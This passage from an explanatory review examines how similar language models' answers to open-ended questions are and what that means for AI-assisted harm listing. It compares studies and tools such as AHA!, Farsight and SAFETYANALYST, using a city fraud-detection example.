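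When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers seemed to fall into just two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, mainly because Jiang and colleagues compared these similarities only with those between answers to unrelated questions, which average about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers that addressed the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median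 for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

They also counted the metaphors in 750 answers from 15 newer models. Of these answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, with some offering several comparisons. There were 37 different comparisons in all, most of them rare. This contradicts the claim about two groups, but anyone who wants a varied list would still find the same idea in four answers out of five. This may not be unique to models, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but dropped them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

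Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took human answers from an existing collection in which volunteers had written about three answers to each question. They put 390 of its questions, in 13 languages, to 23 open models.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From different people | 0.657 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From one model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |

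The fairest comparison, between different people's answers and different models' answers, shows a gap in similarity of 0.093. Models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, while in Basque people's answers were more alike. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's answers and different people's on the two measures the researchers checked this way.

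This provides the missing human comparison, though only for open models and mostly European languages. It doesn't show how many ideas models leave out, because two different ideas about the same question also typically have a similarity of 0.75. None of the three studies involved listing harms. The evidence suggests that models' answers to open-ended questions vary less than people's, but it can't be used to estimate how many harms a list misses as a result.

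### Is instruction tuning to blame?

Instruction tuning may explain some of the skews, because it teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people prefer. This training often uses a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer in a set and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed. People often disagree about whether a harm belongs on a list. If some consider quarterly paperwork a serious harm and others find it too trivial to mention, a reward model could steer models away from mentioning it without anyone intending that.

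The obvious test is to compare a model before and after tuning. Raiyan did this for donations to victims, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues did it for views of the world. Both found differences, but neither asked for a list of harms, and such comparisons have limits even when they do ask the right question:

- Tuning usually combines several kinds of training, including examples of good answers, people's preferences and safety rules. A difference between the two versions doesn't show which of them caused it.
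- A model that hasn't been tuned continues a text instead of answering a question, so it often needs a different prompt. The prompt could then cause the difference.
- An untuned model may produce more nonsense, and nonsense looks varied. Davey and colleagues had this problem with the smallest Gemma models, whose answers in Japanese and Basque seemed diverse because they had broken down into incoherent text.

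Comparisons between model families provide weaker evidence still. Davey and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 and Mistral families gave more varied answers than Aya Expanse, which its developers had tuned for many languages. They speculate that OLMo 2 and Mistral had been tuned less heavily. But the families also differ in training text, size and skill. The researchers also found that the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were, so skill may explain some of the apparent effect of tuning. They did not vary tuning or skill experimentally, and they make no causal claim.

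A better experiment would tune two copies of one untuned model on the same requests, one with lists of vivid harms and the other with equally long lists that also include diffuse and structural harms. If the second copy listed more diffuse harms for plans it had never seen, that would show that changing the tuning data can widen the list. Jiang and colleagues call for solutions of this kind, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang's paper never shows that any change in training makes answers more varied.

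### How one question hides a common harm

Convergence matters most when the user asks for only one harm. Suppose a hundred people each name one thing that could go wrong with the city's fraud-detection software, and 30 of them name the paperwork. A model that varied as much as these people would also name it in 30% of its answers. A model that leans towards typical answers would name it less often. One simple way to represent this leaning is to raise each probability to the fourth power and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

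new probability of harm *i* = *p*ᵢ⁴ / (*p*₁⁴ + *p*₂⁴ + … + *p*ₙ⁴)

Here is what that does to an invented set of answers.

| Harm named | As varied as people | Leaning towards typical answers | Always the most typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments stop by mistake | 45% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Quarterly paperwork | 30% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Stolen records | 15% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Bribes | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |

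The model in the last column never names the paperwork, although nearly a third of people would.

Asking again helps only if the answers vary. If a model names a harm with probability *p* each time, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* separate answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With the model that leans towards typical answers, the official has a 30% chance of seeing the paperwork after two attempts and an 83% chance after ten. The chance stays at zero with the model that always gives the same answer, however often the official asks.

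Asking for a longer list works better than asking for one harm repeatedly, because the second item can't repeat the first. If the leaning model picks its second harm from the remaining ones in the same proportions, a single list of two harms would include the paperwork 93% of the time, more often than ten separate answers would. Even the model that always starts with mistaken payments would have to name something else next.

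Metaphors about time show a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors, although the question asked for one. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in those answers. Most of them came from five of the 15 models, so those models may have been more inventive. Still, the result suggests that rare ideas are easier to find when an answer has room for more than one.

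Rewording the question widens the list only slightly, if at all. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to work out what most models would write and then do something different. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers with no classifiable idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. An official who asks for "unexpected" risks might therefore get stranger wording but few new harms.

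Asking a second model should add more to the list than asking the first one again, since Davey and colleagues found that different models' answers were less alike than repeated answers from the same model. But models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a harm missing from one model's lists may be missing from the other's too.

### Asking about each affected group

Longer lists may still describe the same people over and over. Several tools are designed to prevent this by making the model consider each group of people in turn.

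Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, built a tool of this kind around a grid. It works in four steps:

1. The user describes an AI system, and GPT-3 proposes stakeholders, the people and organisations that the system might affect. They include indirect ones, such as a job applicant's family. Each stakeholder gets a row.
2. Each column describes a way in which the system could misbehave. For example, it might wrongly flag someone or wrongly pass them, once or repeatedly.
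3. For every cell, the tool writes a short scene that ends in an unfinished sentence. For the fraud software, one might read, "You are a claimant's relative. The system flags the claim when it should not. You may be harmed because..."
4. Paid members of the public and GPT-3 each complete the sentence three times.

The researchers tried this on five systems, used for hiring, loans, medical diagnosis, moderating social media and monitoring employees' messages. It produced 4,113 answers, of which only 7% were nonsensical or described no real harm. People and GPT-3 each identified a similar number of kinds of harm, and together they identified more. For the loan system, the average per stakeholder was 9.0 kinds from people, 10.3 from GPT-3 and 13.7 from both. Combining them also doubled the number of answers, so collecting twice as many from either one alone might have achieved part of the gain.

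The kinds of harm differed between the columns for wrongly flagging and wrongly passing someone in most of the systems, but hardly at all between the columns for a single error and a repeated one. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the wording made the repetition too easy to miss. Since repeated small errors are a typical source of diffuse harm, a grid may need to spell out how often the error happens and for how long.

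Nine specialists in responsible AI listed harms themselves before seeing the tool's results. All nine found sensible harms in those results that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on content moderators, despite knowing how hard the job is. This is encouraging, but the specialists were judging for themselves what they would have missed, and the study did not compare the grid with a plain request for the same number of harms.

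*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) replaced the grid with a tree. The tool runs beside the window in which a developer writes instructions for a model. The tree starts with a summary of the planned application and branches into possible uses, the stakeholders in each use, and the harms to each stakeholder. A language model fills in each level when the developer clicks on it, and the developer can correct, delete or add branches. The tool also labels uses as intended, high-stakes or misuse, and shows news reports about similar applications that went wrong.

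The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google, who listed harms without help, used a tool, and then listed harms for a similar application, again without help. Fourteen used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version without the tree, and 14 used a written guide to possible harms.

| Tool | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Simpler version without the tree | +3.00 |
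| Written guide | −0.14 |

When participants could use the tools, they also identified about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. But the harms were no more likely or severe on average. The simpler version produced the larger gain, so it is doubtful that the tree itself increased the count. The tree may have changed which harms people considered, since users of the full version became more inclined to think about people affected only indirectly and about harms that lead to other harms.

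The finding about likelihood and severity is weak because the seven raters hardly agreed. A measure of agreement similar to Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, close to what guessing would produce. For example, three raters scored the likelihood of the same harm, damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary, as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

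### From listing effects to weighing them

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, which first appeared in 2024, used stakeholders for a different purpose. Their system decides whether a request to a chatbot is safe to answer. It first imagines that the chatbot helps, then lists everyone whom the help might affect, the harmful and beneficial actions that could follow, and the effects of each action on each stakeholder. Every effect gets a label for likelihood, extent and whether it would happen immediately. The system then adds up all the effects:

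harmfulness = sum over all effects of γ × *W*(action) × *W*(likelihood) × *W*(extent) × *W*(immediacy)

Each *W* is a weight, and γ reduces the influence of delayed effects and of benefits, which count as negative. The researchers set all 28 adjustable numbers to best match 500 requests already labeled as harmful or harmless.

On public tests of harmful requests, the system scored 81.2 on F1, which reaches 100 only if a system catches every harmful request and raises no false alarms. GPT-4 scored 81.6 and the best specialised competitor scored 71.7. The system explains each decision, but took 6.12 seconds per request, compared with 0.22 seconds for that competitor. For harmful requests, it listed an average of 15 stakeholders, with 3.9 harmful actions per stakeholder and 3.6 effects per action, or roughly 210 harmful effects per request.

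Most of those effects can have little influence on the decision, because the fitted weights for unlikely effects were close to zero and minor harms also counted for almost nothing. "Unlikely" covers every chance below 30%, so a 25% chance of mass evictions would be in the same class as a one-in-a-thousand chance of an arrest. The quarterly paperwork doesn't fit the scale well either. "Minor" harms are temporary and isolated, but the paperwork places a small burden on each of the 50,000 claimants.

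A harm can therefore appear on the list and still make no difference to the decision. Anyone can see the weights and change them, so a city could give unlikely or minor effects more weight and check how its decisions changed, which it can't do with a model that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The F1 score doesn't show whether the lists are complete, because a system can reject a dangerous request for one good reason and miss every other harm. In a separate check, 126 people mostly agreed that the listed effects were plausible, but their agreement doesn't show whether any effects were missing.

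### What later tools changed

Newer tools also consider stakeholders, but are designed to do so more specifically. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) has a model judge the same risk from several stakeholders' points of view and shows where those views conflict. With the fraud software, the city's auditors might accept a harm that claimants would not. However, the model invents these stakeholders, and the paper concedes that they may not capture the complexity of real situations.

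*RiskLens* (2026) builds on Farsight's use of past incidents. Farsight retrieved news reports whose wording resembled the developer's instructions, and some participants found the reports irrelevant. For a mathematics tutor, for example, it retrieved general articles about chatbots making things up. *RiskLens* instead examines how to rank past incidents using a product's technical features, operation and users. This should produce more relevant examples, but it can't produce a harm that never became an incident, and the quarterly paperwork probably never did.

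### The costs of a wider list

The grid produced about 820 answers per system, which would take an official almost seven hours to read at 30 seconds each. Several specialists in the study by Buçinca and colleagues worried that the tool replaced the work of thinking of harms with the work of sorting them. Grouping the answers would help a great deal, since the researchers could sort all 4,113 into just over 50 kinds. But a group called "economic strain" could hide the one answer about relatives abroad, so the official should read at least one example for each stakeholder within a group.

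Wider lists also contain more far-fetched items. Farsight suggested that scammers might use the mathematics tutor to explain complicated investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this useful, while others found it unrealistic. Long lists of harms with no suggested remedies left some people anxious or overwhelmed. Wang and colleagues compare this to hospitals, where staff who hear too many unimportant alarms begin to ignore them all.

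Every template also has omissions of its own, and a long list can make them harder to suspect. The grid in *AHA!* would probably have a row for claimants' relatives, so filling it in could well turn up the money that stops arriving in Senegal. But its columns describe errors by the AI system, and the quarterly paperwork is part of the plan, so no cell covers it. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their tool to find harms from intended or malicious uses.

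Adding a column headed "The system works exactly as planned" would give the grid a place for the paperwork. To test whether the grid itself helps, an auditor should compare 40 harms listed using the grid with 40 listed in answer to a plain question. If one list is longer, any benefit might come from its length rather than from the grid.

### Asking the people affected

Tools can suggest which people to worry about, but they can't provide accounts of what has happened to them. Wang and colleagues write that, ideally, people likely to experience the harms or experts in the relevant field would have judged their participants' lists. They lacked the time and money for this, so they used specialists in responsible AI. The members of the public who completed the scenes for *AHA!* were English speakers in North America. When asked whether an AI system had ever harmed them, only about 15% of those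 who answered believed one had.

Even so, these people and GPT-3 tended to list different kinds of harm. Overall, people more often mentioned damage to reputations, legal trouble and demeaning treatment, while GPT-3 more often mentioned poor service and lost resources. People directly affected would presumably add more, but none of these studies compared a tool's list with theirs.

At the $15 an hour that Buçinca and colleagues paid on average, 30 half-hour interviews with claimants would cost the city $225, plus staff time. If one claimant in ten would mention a problem, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one who would. If only one in a hundred would mention it, the chance falls to 26%, and a model's list may be a better way to find the problem.

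The city could therefore use a model to draw up the list of groups, then ask members of each group an open question before showing them any harms. Claimants who see a model's list first may talk mainly about the harms on it, just as survey respondents tend to choose from the options they are given. Some of the specialists who tried *AHA!* wanted developers to think of harms themselves before seeing the tool's answers, because they feared that teams would otherwise copy them. After the interviews, the city can show claimants the model's list and ask which items are wrong, which matter most and what is still missing.
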